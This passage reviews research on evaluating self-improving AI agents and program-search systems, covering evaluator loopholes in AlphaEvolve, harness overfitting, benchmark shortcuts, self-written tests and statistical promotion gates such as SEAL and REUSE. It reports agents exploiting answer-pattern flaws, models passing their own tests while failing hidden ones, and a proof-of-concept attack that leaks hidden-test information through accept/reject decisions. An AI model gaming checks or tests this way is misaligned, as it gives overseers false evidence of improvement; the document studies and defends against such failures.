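- In a search for polygons with many equal distances between corners, AlphaEvolve could have scored well by moving corners very close together. The evaluator divided the error by the square of the shortest side, which made this unprofitable.
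- For a problem about polynomials, the researchers compared a fast evaluator that used approximate arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions.

All of these repairs depended on people who understood the problem. An area below a proven minimum is easy to recognize as an error, but on an open problem, a loophole that produced a small, plausible improvement would be much harder to spot. That is a good reason to check the final construction with a separate, stricter program, which the researchers sometimes did. For a problem about polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1, they sampled few points during the search and more afterwards.

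### From small cases to large ones

A construction can be valid at every size the evaluator tests and still mislead about larger sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two modes. In "search mode", a program only has to find a good object of a given size. In "generalizer mode", it has to work for any size, and its score is its average performance over a range of sizes.

Search mode usually did best on small cases. One task was to spread points over a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the known optimum for 12 points, but for 200 points its minimum distance was 0.2608, compared with the record of 0.2610. Its programs often handled particular small numbers of points as special cases before trying general optimization. On the polynomial problem, its results were comparable to earlier ones up to about degree 40 and then got worse.

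Generalizer mode was less successful on the problem of overlapping thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a known construction by Uri Keich for fixed numbers of triangles within 5 to 10 steps. When the researchers asked for a general rule, its first programs did worse than Keich's construction, especially for large numbers of triangles. They then gave it Keich's construction as a hint, and it produced a rule that worked for any number of triangles but whose results worsened abruptly just after each power of two. Another prompt made these drops smaller.

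The clearest warning comes from the problem of finding sets of N numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime, whose set of sums and set of products are both small. In the best known constructions, the sizes of these two sets grow like N^1.5. With primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The researchers' analysis suggested that the advantage came from the modest size of N and would disappear as N grew. The evaluator counted correctly at every size it tested, but even primes around a billion were too small to settle the question.

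AlphaEvolve sometimes did better with less data. When the researchers wanted a rule that worked for all problem sizes, they got better results by showing AlphaEvolve the best solutions for small sizes only. This is only an observation from their experiments, but it fits with Bertran and colleagues' finding that agents did just as well with one bit of feedback as with full scores.

A proof can turn good scores at many sizes into an exact result. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction that did well on many large primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proved a formula for its size, and another Google system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form the proof checker Lean could verify. The proof covers infinitely many primes, including ones nobody tested. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so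 the mathematicians checked it by hand.

### Simpler searches on the same budget

An exact score shows that a construction is good, but it gives little evidence of whether AlphaEvolve's elaborate search was necessary. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One baseline asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. The other, sequential sampling, showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores. AlphaEvolve isn't public, so the researchers compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same basic prompts and a budget of $20 per problem.

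Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four. These are some of the results, where higher is better:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
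| Points that avoid small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The last row is a large exception. It is consistent with Novikov and colleagues' own tests, in which AlphaEvolve did much worse on touching spheres and matrix multiplication without its evolutionary search. They ran each version three times. AlphaEvolve's budget for the published results is unknown and probably far larger than $20, and Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. The comparison shows that simple searches can do well, but not that they could replace AlphaEvolve on its hardest problems.

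How people set up a problem seems to matter more than the search method. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all three of their methods reached 0.3482. When Georgiev and colleagues switched to a different family of polynomials, AlphaEvolve itself reached 0.3216. Hints matter too, as ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle packing in all three runs with an expert's prompt but in only one of three with a basic one.

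*CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents another open-source system, reports that it beat AlphaEvolve's score of 2.93794 on a circle-packing problem with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini. Anyone can check an exact result like this by confirming that the circles don't overlap. There is no equivalent check for a scheduler or an image-processing program, so the hidden data matters there. For example, when Gideoni and colleagues evolved agents to answer maths questions, the agents' accuracy dropped by more than 10% from validation to test.

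In *CVEvolve*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a holdout test into a search for programs that process scientific images, such as X-ray scans. After each round, a separate agent runs the new program on data the search agent never sees, records the error and removes the data from the workspace. The researchers note that search systems such as AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, typically have no built-in way to track a hidden score after every round.

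Du and colleagues found that holdout tests helped them identify programs that generalized better than later, over-optimized ones. This is a good use of holdout tests, but once researchers use the holdout error to choose the winning program, that error is subject to the winner's curse too, so reporting the result requires a third dataset.

### Use since 2025

A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next generation of AI chips. It reports that AlphaEvolve cut the extra data that the Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and errors from a system that helps read DNA by 30%. Among outside customers, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%.

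These figures come from Google and its customers, and the announcement doesn't describe the test data or how the companies measured the gains. Some of the results are also further from practical use than they sound. AlphaEvolve helped a model find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, but according to Kohli, one of the system's developers, it has shown its potential to stabilize grids only in simulations.

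AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Customers will now write more of the evaluation functions, and writing a good one can take a long time. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. A company that writes its evaluator in an afternoon may get a program that scores well in the simulator without helping the business.

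## Keeping development tasks apart from held-out tasks

Proposing and approving changes on the same tasks can make an agent worse even as its score on those tasks rises. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) tested this with a DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent that answers questions by selecting evidence paragraphs and consulting a memory of past cases. The loop used the same 20 questions for ten rounds and kept any change that raised the score on them. Averaged over five runs, the gain on those questions reached 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the agent scored 2.2 points lower than at the start.

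### What the proposer may see

The proposer sees the logs and scores from the development tasks and nothing from the final held-out tasks, but systems differ in how much it may learn from the promotion test. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026), which evolves harnesses for tasks that combine several kinds of media, gives its proposer only aggregate results. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an add-on that lets a proposer try out draft edits and rewrite its own tools, provides more. After each round, the proposer receives its accuracy on the 50 validation tasks that serve as the promotion test, along with the identifiers of the tasks that its last edit fixed or broke. It never sees the tasks or their logs.

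Each extra piece of feedback makes the promotion score less trustworthy. Wang, Ge and colleagues prove a limit on how far the score of the selected harness can exceed its population performance on average:

expected overstatement ≤ √((ln F + ln(T + 1)) ÷ 2m)

Here F is the number of different feedback histories that the proposer could receive, T is the number of rounds and m is the number of promotion tasks. For six rounds and 50 tasks, the formula gives these limits:

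| Feedback after each round | Limit on the expected overstatement |
|---|---|
| None | 14 points |
| Whether the new version is the best so far | 25 points |
| The exact score | 51 points |
| Which tasks changed from pass to fail or back | No useful limit |

These are worst cases, and the real overstatement is probably much smaller. Still, VERSE's own summaries fall into the last row, so the theorem doesn't protect its promotion scores. The evidence for VERSE has to come from its final held-out tasks.

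### Splitting by repository, date, language or benchmark

The easiest way to split a benchmark is to assign tasks at random. This catches changes that fit individual tasks but misses changes that fit whatever the tasks have in common. SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 projects, so after a random split most held-out tasks come from projects that the proposer has already studied. The unusual test command in the invented example would help on both development and held-out tasks, so it would look like a general improvement.

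*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evolves a harness on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and holds out the other 450. It also rejects any edit that names a particular task or test function, or that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. This rule should stop crude memorization, but it would still allow an edit that helps only on Django tasks.

Other splits test more:

- Splitting by repository shows whether a change helps on projects with different conventions.
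- Splitting by date can keep out contaminated tasks, if the held-out ones are recent enough.
- Splitting by programming language shows whether a change depends on one language's tools.
- Holding out a whole benchmark also changes the task format and the way the evaluator marks solutions. This is why the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot after evolving on SWE-bench was persuasive.

VERSE combines several of these. Its tasks come from SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub problems that grows every month. The researchers took 110 development and 50 validation tasks from releases up to February 2026. The first test set has 108 Python tasks from the March release, none from the same repositories as the development and validation tasks. The second has 107 tasks from the July release, 87 of them in Go, Java, Rust or TypeScript.

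With Qwen3.8-27B attempting the tasks, the existing method Meta-Harness gained 5.2 points over the starting harness on the first test set and 1.2 on the second. The difference is about four tasks in a single evolution run, so it could be luck. But all four existing methods tested finished within two points of the starting harness on the second set. With VERSE added, the same methods finished 2.8 to 10.3 points above it, so changes found on Python tasks can carry over to other languages.

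Researchers can also widen the development set. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes tasks from five benchmarks in every training batch, so an edit has to work for all five. It then tests the harness on five more benchmarks.

A more distant test set also makes a failure harder to interpret. *GDPevo* (2026) points out that if training and test tasks are unrelated, experience from training may not help on the test. A flat score would then be weak evidence about whether the agent can learn. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) avoids this by pairing 528 training tasks with 267 test tasks that each need a procedure the training tasks teach.

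The right split depends on what the researchers want to claim. A company that maintains only Django would benefit from a Django-specific command, and the fairest test for that company is a split by date within that one repository. Researchers who claim to have built a better coding agent need, at a minimum, held-out tasks from new repositories.

### Leaks that a split doesn't stop

Tasks in separate sets can still share a flaw. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found one in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option says that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. The option making this claim is the right answer all 21 times. Three harness-evolution methods picked up this pattern and built it into their harnesses.

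The held-out questions have the same flaw. One evolved harness for the very small model Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 held-out questions with this option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall held-out score of 60% is therefore very weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

Information about held-out tasks can also come from the proposer's own knowledge. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the harness for the same small model. The harness was a 503-line program that included a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, and it never called the small model. It solved every search task. Harnesses of this kind also did almost perfectly on held-out tasks, including types of chore that the researchers had kept out of the search. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus already knew the benchmark from its training. If so, no division of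 ALFWorld's tasks would have helped, and only a benchmark unfamiliar to the proposer would give a fair test.

To detect such shortcuts, they have an agent read the evolved harness and disable anything that exploits the benchmark, with a person checking its decisions. They also give the starting harness as much computing per task as the evolved one uses. The gain then splits into three parts:

- overfitting = evolved harness − evolved harness with the shortcuts disabled
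- extra computing = starting harness with a matched budget − starting harness
- remainder = evolved harness with the shortcuts disabled − starting harness with a matched budget

Across the 21 combinations of model, method and benchmark that showed a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%. The 54% comes mostly from LiveMath and ALFWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, the audit found overfitting in only one of five combinations, where it accounted for 23% of the gain.

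However, two of the other four SWE-bench harnesses did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks, although the audit had put their entire gain in the remainder. Ding and colleagues treat the remainder as an upper limit on real improvement, and these two cases show that real improvement can be well below that limit. A harness's score can come from luck, or from many small choices that no reviewer would call a shortcut. Auditing the code and testing on held-out tasks each catch failures that the other misses, so it makes sense to do both.

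### Dividing a limited number of tasks

Every task moved into the held-out set leaves the proposer one fewer to learn from, but a promotion test with only 10 tasks can barely distinguish a useful change from a useless one. If two harnesses disagree on 20% of tasks, the standard error of the measured gain is about 14 percentage points on 10 tasks, 8 on 34, 4.5 on 100 and 2 on 450.

The loop runs the development tasks in every round, but researchers run the final tasks only twice, once for the first agent and once for the last, so the final set can be larger. A sensible division of a 500-task benchmark might be 100 tasks for development, 100 for promotion and 300 for the final report, which would reduce the standard error of the reported gain to about 2.6 points.

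Version 2 of Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, too few to divide well, so Wang, Ge and colleagues kept all of them for the final test. They trained on 104 tasks from version 1 and validated mostly on a related set called Terminal-Bench-Lite.

A separate promotion set helps on average. In 15 of 18 VERSE runs, the harness with the best validation score did at least as well on the first test set as the harness from the last round. Ding and colleagues found that choosing by validation score instead of search score gave a better held-out result in 10 of 16 cases and a worse one in the other 6. The benefit fades as the loop reuses the promotion tasks.

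Researchers can lose the benefit of a good split if they report a single score that combines development and held-out tasks. *RSIHub* (2026) divides its benchmarks into training, gate and sealed tasks, and reports that every method raised a simple agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 7.8 to 13.5 points. Those gains are for the full benchmark, including the tasks that the proposer learned from. Some configurations also gained on the sealed tasks, but the transfer was uneven.

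### Harness evolution on an equal budget

Held-out tasks show whether a gain is real, but not whether changing the harness was a good use of the computing. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing updated and frozen agents under matched conditions, and Wang and colleagues did this for harness evolution in July 2026. They gave four methods the same budget of five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the unmodified harness and picks one.
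- Sequential refinement also keeps the harness fixed, but each attempt builds on the previous one.
- Harness evolution produces a series of harnesses, each shared by all tasks.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for every task.

All four started from a minimal harness with a single command-line tool. For harness evolution, the researchers used a published system called AHE. They ran each method twice on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. These are the averages across the three models:

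| Method | Without test feedback | With test feedback | With test feedback, solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | not applicable |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without test feedback, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged. GPT-5.4 dropped the most, from 75.3% to 69.7%. Parallel sampling, in which the model chose the best of its five answers, improved all three models.

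With test feedback, it is unfair to compare harness evolution's 69.7% with parallel sampling's 82.0%. The parallel sampling score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passes the benchmark's own tests, which nobody has in ordinary use. Counted the same way, harness evolution solved 79.0%, and a 3-point difference on 89 tasks could easily be noise. It is fairer to conclude that five attempts with a changing harness worked about as well as five with a fixed one. A study that credits harness evolution with every task solved along the way is therefore mostly measuring the benefit of extra attempts.

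This comparison leaves out one advantage of harness evolution, which is that an evolved harness needs only one attempt on each new task, while parallel sampling needs five. If the evolved harness were better on new tasks, the compute it saved would soon exceed the compute used in the search.

### The held-out test

Wang and colleagues therefore split the 89 tasks into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. They evolved a harness on the training tasks with test feedback, chose a version by its validation score and ran it on the test tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average stayed at 63.2%.

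This is good evidence against a large improvement, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. On 34 tasks, a single run's score has a standard error of about 8 points. Comparing the two harnesses on the same tasks, twice and with three models, reduces the error in the average change to perhaps 3 to 5 points, so a real gain of 5 points could go unnoticed. The 10 validation tasks were also too few to identify the best version reliably.

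Five rounds is a short search compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 iterations. Wang and colleagues reran the search for ten rounds on Claude Opus 4.6, and the evolved harness scored 63.0% on the held-out tasks, against 63.3% for the starting one. Doubling the search gave no sign of improvement, though this doesn't show what 80 rounds would do.

They also switched off AHE's "explore agent", which looks outside the loop for harnesses that other people have tuned for the benchmark. The full system might have scored higher, but a harness someone else tuned on Terminal-Bench may already be fitted to the held-out tasks. Removing the explore agent was the right choice for testing whether the loop itself learns anything general.

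The weakest part of the paper is its explanation of the flat result, which the researchers attribute to "severe overfitting". Even when they evolved and tested on the same 89 tasks, the single-attempt gain averaged only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. Their printed examples of memorized fixes, such as exact instructions for counting the tokens in one dataset, come from harness scaling, which is meant to adapt to a single task. Another of their explanations fits better. A command-line tool and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that these models can solve, so a better harness can add little.

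### Adapting to one game at a time

Wang and colleagues got much better results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. The score for each level is the human's action count divided by the agent's, squared, with a cap slightly above human level, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%.

The agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game, using either a fixed harness or one that it could extend during play. Over the 25 public games, the extendable harness raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Letting the agent keep notes was enough to raise the scores to 59.3 and 25.9, and most of the remaining gain came from tools that the agent wrote for itself.

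In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols that it kept misreading. With notes alone, it used 1,415 actions and cleared one of six levels. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that read the pixels exactly and compared symbols under rotation and reflection. It then cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

These gains are real, but they show adaptation, not generalization. The agent built a harness for one game and was scored on that same game, with no held-out tasks. Several of the tools were useful only for a particular level. That was acceptable because the goal was to win the game, much as the goal for AlphaEvolve was to find a valid construction. To claim that the agent had become better at games in general, the researchers would have to freeze the harness after some games and test it on others.

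### Evolving without any task score

A loop can also avoid overfitting to its promotion tasks by not having any. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built a system called ELITE that evolves a coding agent without running it on a benchmark. Each of its ten generations has four steps:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
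2. The agent implements each one separately, starting from the same parent.
3. Scripts discard versions that don't compile, can't load their tools or change files they shouldn't.
4. The agent compares the remaining versions, decides which ideas are compatible and writes one new version that combines them. If this passes further checks of basic operation, it replaces the parent.

A language model's judgement of the code therefore replaces the score, backed by checks that the agent still runs. In one generation, one version reported whether a command had failed but hung on long outputs, while another handled long outputs but didn't report failures. The combined version reported failures and handled long outputs. A benchmark score would have shown only which of the two original versions did better overall.

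The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, which both evolved on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems from real projects. They then tested the final agents on 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the scores are averages of three evolution runs:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
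|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two score-driven systems may have partly overfitted to SWE-bench Pro, but ELITE's results suggest that overfitting may not explain the whole difference. ELITE used no SWE-bench Pro scores in its loop, yet it gained 25.6 points on that benchmark, 9.3 on Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot. The harness evidently matters more on some benchmarks than on others, so a gain can shrink when a system moves to a new benchmark, even without overfitting.

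An ablation gives more direct evidence. When the researchers scored all seven versions on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best, the final agent reached 91.7% on Pro but only 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. Selecting by score helped on Pro and apparently hurt on the other two benchmarks, though this was a single run.

The comparison with the other systems has several gaps:

- The transfer sets are small. ELITE's gain on Verified is fewer than five tasks out of 50, and its gain on Polyglot is fewer than three. Repeating the evolution three times doesn't help with this, because every run faced the same tasks. The Verified tasks also come from only two projects, Django and Sphinx.
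- The search budgets differ. Judging by the reported speeds and running times, ELITE tried about 80 modifications, compared with about 25 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 59 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It was still much cheaper, at about $8 against $45 and $30, because it ran no benchmark tasks.
- The paper compares the cost of evolving the agents but not the cost of running them. One of ELITE's changes makes the agent review its patch after finishing, which adds computing to every task. An equal-budget baseline would show how much of the gain comes from this.

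Removing the score also doesn't remove contamination. The prompts tell the model not to use benchmark identifiers or hidden tests, but a model whose training data included SWE-bench could still favour changes that suit that benchmark, as Opus apparently did with ALFWorld.

A loop without scores also can't detect when the agent gets worse. When the researchers scored the agent from one run afterwards, performance had dropped after two of the five accepted updates. When they removed the validity checks, the final agents averaged 52.0% across the three benchmarks, well below the starting agent's 62.7%. ELITE avoids overfitting to a promotion test through repeated use, but its users would still need held-out tasks to find out whether the new agent is better than their current one.

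## Hidden promotion tests and the statistics of accepting a change

Unlike ELITE, most self-modifying agents use a score to decide which changes to keep. Hiding the promotion test from the proposer makes that score more trustworthy, but every decision still gives the proposer some information about the test. Each decision also needs enough evidence to rule out luck, which is hard to get from a few hundred tasks.

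### Tests that the agent writes itself

A promotion test is least trustworthy when the agent can edit it. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model edited both its program and the tests it used to check the program. The researchers also scored each program on a hidden evaluation.

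Seven models worked on five games, and all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests. On the hidden evaluation, 15 of them did worse than random play. In Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and a human scores 30.5, GPT-5.5's program got a perfect score on its own tests and 7.4 on the hidden evaluation. Part of the gap may come from the hidden evaluation being harder, because it changed how the games behave in ways the models couldn't see.

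Stricter rules for the agent's own tests didn't help. One rule allowed the model only to strengthen its tests, and another required tests that a trivial program would fail. In Breakout, each rule left four of six models with worse programs than they produced with no rule.

Their remedy, SEAL, adds a sealed audit, which is a fixed set of hidden games that the agent can't read or change. A candidate passes if

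candidate's audit score ≥ incumbent's audit score − slack

and the agent learns only whether it passed. After a rejection, the loop restores the old program and the old tests. With SEAL, all six models ended with better Breakout programs than without it, and Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 7.9 to 30.0.

The evidence that secrecy matters is weaker. When the researchers revealed the audit scores, five of the six models did worse and one did the same. But they ran each model only three times, and the results varied widely. The largest drop was from 35.1 to 12.7, for a model whose scores ranged over about 52 points across its three runs with SEAL. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain over having no gate came from being able to reject and undo bad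 edits, even when the agent wrote the tests.

SEAL blocks clear drops in performance, but it doesn't certify improvements. With a slack of 5%, ten promotions in a row could each make the agent 5% worse, which would lower its score by 40%. The audit is also only a sample. In one run, SEAL accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the hidden evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected the next 19 candidates, so the run kept the worse program.

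### How accept and reject decisions leak

An audit that returns only "accept" or "reject" still leaks information about the hidden tasks, because its decision depends on them and the proposer builds on that decision. Sun and colleagues prove this with an attack in which the proposer gives each candidate a meaningless quirk that happens to help on some hidden tasks and hurt on others. The proposer also adds a small real improvement, sized so that the candidate passes only if its quirk helps overall on the hidden tasks. Every promoted candidate is then a real improvement, but the proposer also learns which quirks helped on those tasks.

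Finally, the proposer combines all the lucky quirks into one candidate with no real improvement. If each of 25 quirks was lucky by 2 standard errors, together they are lucky by about 10 standard errors (2 × √25), enough to pass almost any fixed threshold. Sun and colleagues designed the attack to prove a limit, and nobody has reported a self-modifying agent doing this deliberately. But any proposer that builds on promoted changes collects some lucky quirks. For the class of tests they study, the threshold has to keep rising as promotions accumulate, or the attack eventually succeeds.

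The amount of leakage depends on what the proposer sees. Suppose it submits one candidate per round for 20 rounds, the hidden test has 500 tasks, and the agent starts at 40%. Counting the possible sequences of answers gives an upper limit on what it can learn, where one bit is one yes-or-no answer:

| What the proposer sees after each round | Most it can learn in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| The result on every task | 10,000 bits |
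| The exact score | about 180 bits |
| The Ladder with a 5-point step | about 28 bits |
| Accept or reject | 20 bits |

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder in 2015 for competition leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. In this example, the proposer would see at most 12 new scores however many candidates it tried. The Ladder is meant to keep the best published score close to the truth, but it doesn't guarantee that each new leader is a real improvement.

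Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout compares a candidate's development score with its hidden score. If the two are close, it returns the development score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden tasks. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. It therefore reveals information about the hidden tasks mainly when the proposer has overfitted to the development tasks.

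The reusable holdout suits large datasets, but agent benchmarks are small. If an agent solves 40% of tasks, its scores on 100 development tasks and 100 hidden ones would typically differ by 7 points by chance. The threshold would have to be so large that moderate overfitting would go unnoticed.

### REUSE step by step

Sun and colleagues' REUSE procedure reveals only the promotion decision and makes the test stricter to allow for what that decision leaks. Each round has five steps:

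1. The proposer suggests K candidates, using the development tasks and the earlier promotion decisions.
2. The incumbent and every candidate attempt the same n hidden tasks. A win is a task that only the candidate solves, and a loss is one that only the incumbent solves. Ties don't count.
3. An exact sign test gives the probability of at least that many wins if every disagreement were a fair coin flip.
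4. The candidate passes if this probability is at most half of an error budget, δ. The other half pays for a lower bound on the size of the gain.
5. If several candidates pass, the one with the largest measured gain becomes the incumbent. The proposer learns only which candidate, if any, the loop promoted.

The error budget for each comparison is

δ = α × w × v ÷ (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

with w = 1 ÷ (t(t + 1)) and v = 1 ÷ ((p + 1)(p + 2)). Here α is the acceptable risk of any false promotion in the whole run, t is the current round and p is the number of promotions so far. The weights w and v spread the risk over rounds and promotions. Each set of weights adds up to at most 1, so the total risk stays within α however long the run lasts.

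C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p of the previous t − 1 rounds. Each promotion picked one of K candidates, so multiplying by K^p gives the number of possible decision histories with p promotions. The last factor of K accounts for the choice among the current candidates.

Once the development data and the proposer's random choices are fixed, each history leads to one incumbent and one set of candidates. Counting histories therefore turns adaptive dependence into an ordinary multiple-testing problem. REUSE divides the error budget α over every comparison that could arise, including those that never happen. With α = 0.05, the probability that every promotion in the run is a real improvement is at least 95%.

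### What this requires of a small benchmark

Suppose α = 0.05, the proposer submits one candidate per round, and the loop has reached round 20 with three earlier promotions. Then w = 1/420, v = 1/20 and C(19, 3) = 969, so

δ = 0.05 ÷ (420 × 20 × 969) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹

Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect:

smallest detectable gain ≈ √(2d × ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ n)

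where d is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree. If d is 20%, the formula gives about 12.5 points on 500 tasks and 2.8 points on 10,000. In the exact test on 500 tasks with 100 disagreements, the candidate needs at least 79 wins to 21 losses.

Few single edits to a harness produce gains that large. Even a candidate that broke nothing would have to fix 29 tasks the incumbent fails, because the probability of a fair coin landing heads 28 times in a row is slightly above this δ. If the candidate and incumbent disagree on 20% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, that is about 18 tasks, so the candidate would fail the promotion test even if it won all of them.

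Most of this strictness comes from testing in many rounds rather than from adaptive dependence. On 500 tasks, the formula gives 12.5 points with the 969 possible histories and 10.1 without them. In the first round, before there is any history, it gives 6.4.

On a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, a loop should use the hidden test rarely. If it develops several changes on other tasks and submits them together, so that round 20 becomes the fourth use of the hidden test, the smallest detectable gain on 500 tasks falls from 12.5 to 8.8 points. The test can then show that the combination helped, but not which changes were responsible.

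### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from land measurements. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight new configurations of a standard machine-learning program, changing at most two settings at a time. The hidden promotion set had 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and they ran every method 30 times at each size. They estimated the real gain from each promotion on 50,000 further examples and counted the promotion as false if the estimate was zero or negative.

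| Promotion rule | Final gain, 2,000 examples | False promotions | Final gain, 10,000 examples | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the round's candidates | 7.04 points | 75 of 390 | 7.19 points | 71 of 426 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 89 of 429 | 6.85 | 59 of 410 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 | 3 of 243 |
| 5% risk divided over all 1,600 tests | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
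| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

The Elite rule, inspired by AlphaEvolve, chooses each parent at random from the four highest scorers so far. With 2,000 examples, 20.7% of its promotions were false.

REUSE prevented false promotions, but this barely changed the final result. Promoting the best candidate each round led to 75 false promotions on the smaller set and still ended with the same gain as REUSE. The worst of the 75 lowered the score by 0.89 points, and later real gains more than made up for such losses. Some of the 75 may not have been harmful, since an estimate from 50,000 examples can't distinguish a tiny loss from no change.

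Unlike most self-modifying agents, REUSE also had a large development set. Its proposer could refine a draft on 20,000 examples, and it submitted the draft to the hidden test only after a clear gain there. In follow-up runs, it used the hidden test only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues made a version of REUSE query the hidden set in every round, it promoted one candidate per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. That version is a better guide to what to expect from a loop without a large development set.

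The experiment doesn't show that correcting for adaptive dependence was necessary, because the rule that divided the 5% risk equally over all 1,600 tests doesn't correct for it and also made no false promotions. That rule gained much less than REUSE on the smaller set, probably mainly because it tested every candidate on the hidden set instead of screening first.

Another ablation does show that the hidden test was useful. The researchers cut the development set to 500 examples and let weaker drafts reach a hidden set of 10,000. Across ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that weren't real improvements. A version without the hidden test promoted six false improvements, the worst of which lowered performance by 0.56 points. The final gains of the two versions didn't differ significantly.

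REUSE also keeps a running lower bound on total progress. With 2,000 examples, this bound averaged 0.92 points when the real gain was 7.02. Comparing the final system directly with the starting one raised the bound to 3.10 points.

Covertype differs greatly from an agent benchmark because its results don't vary between runs and even the smaller hidden set is four times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

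### Testing one candidate at a time

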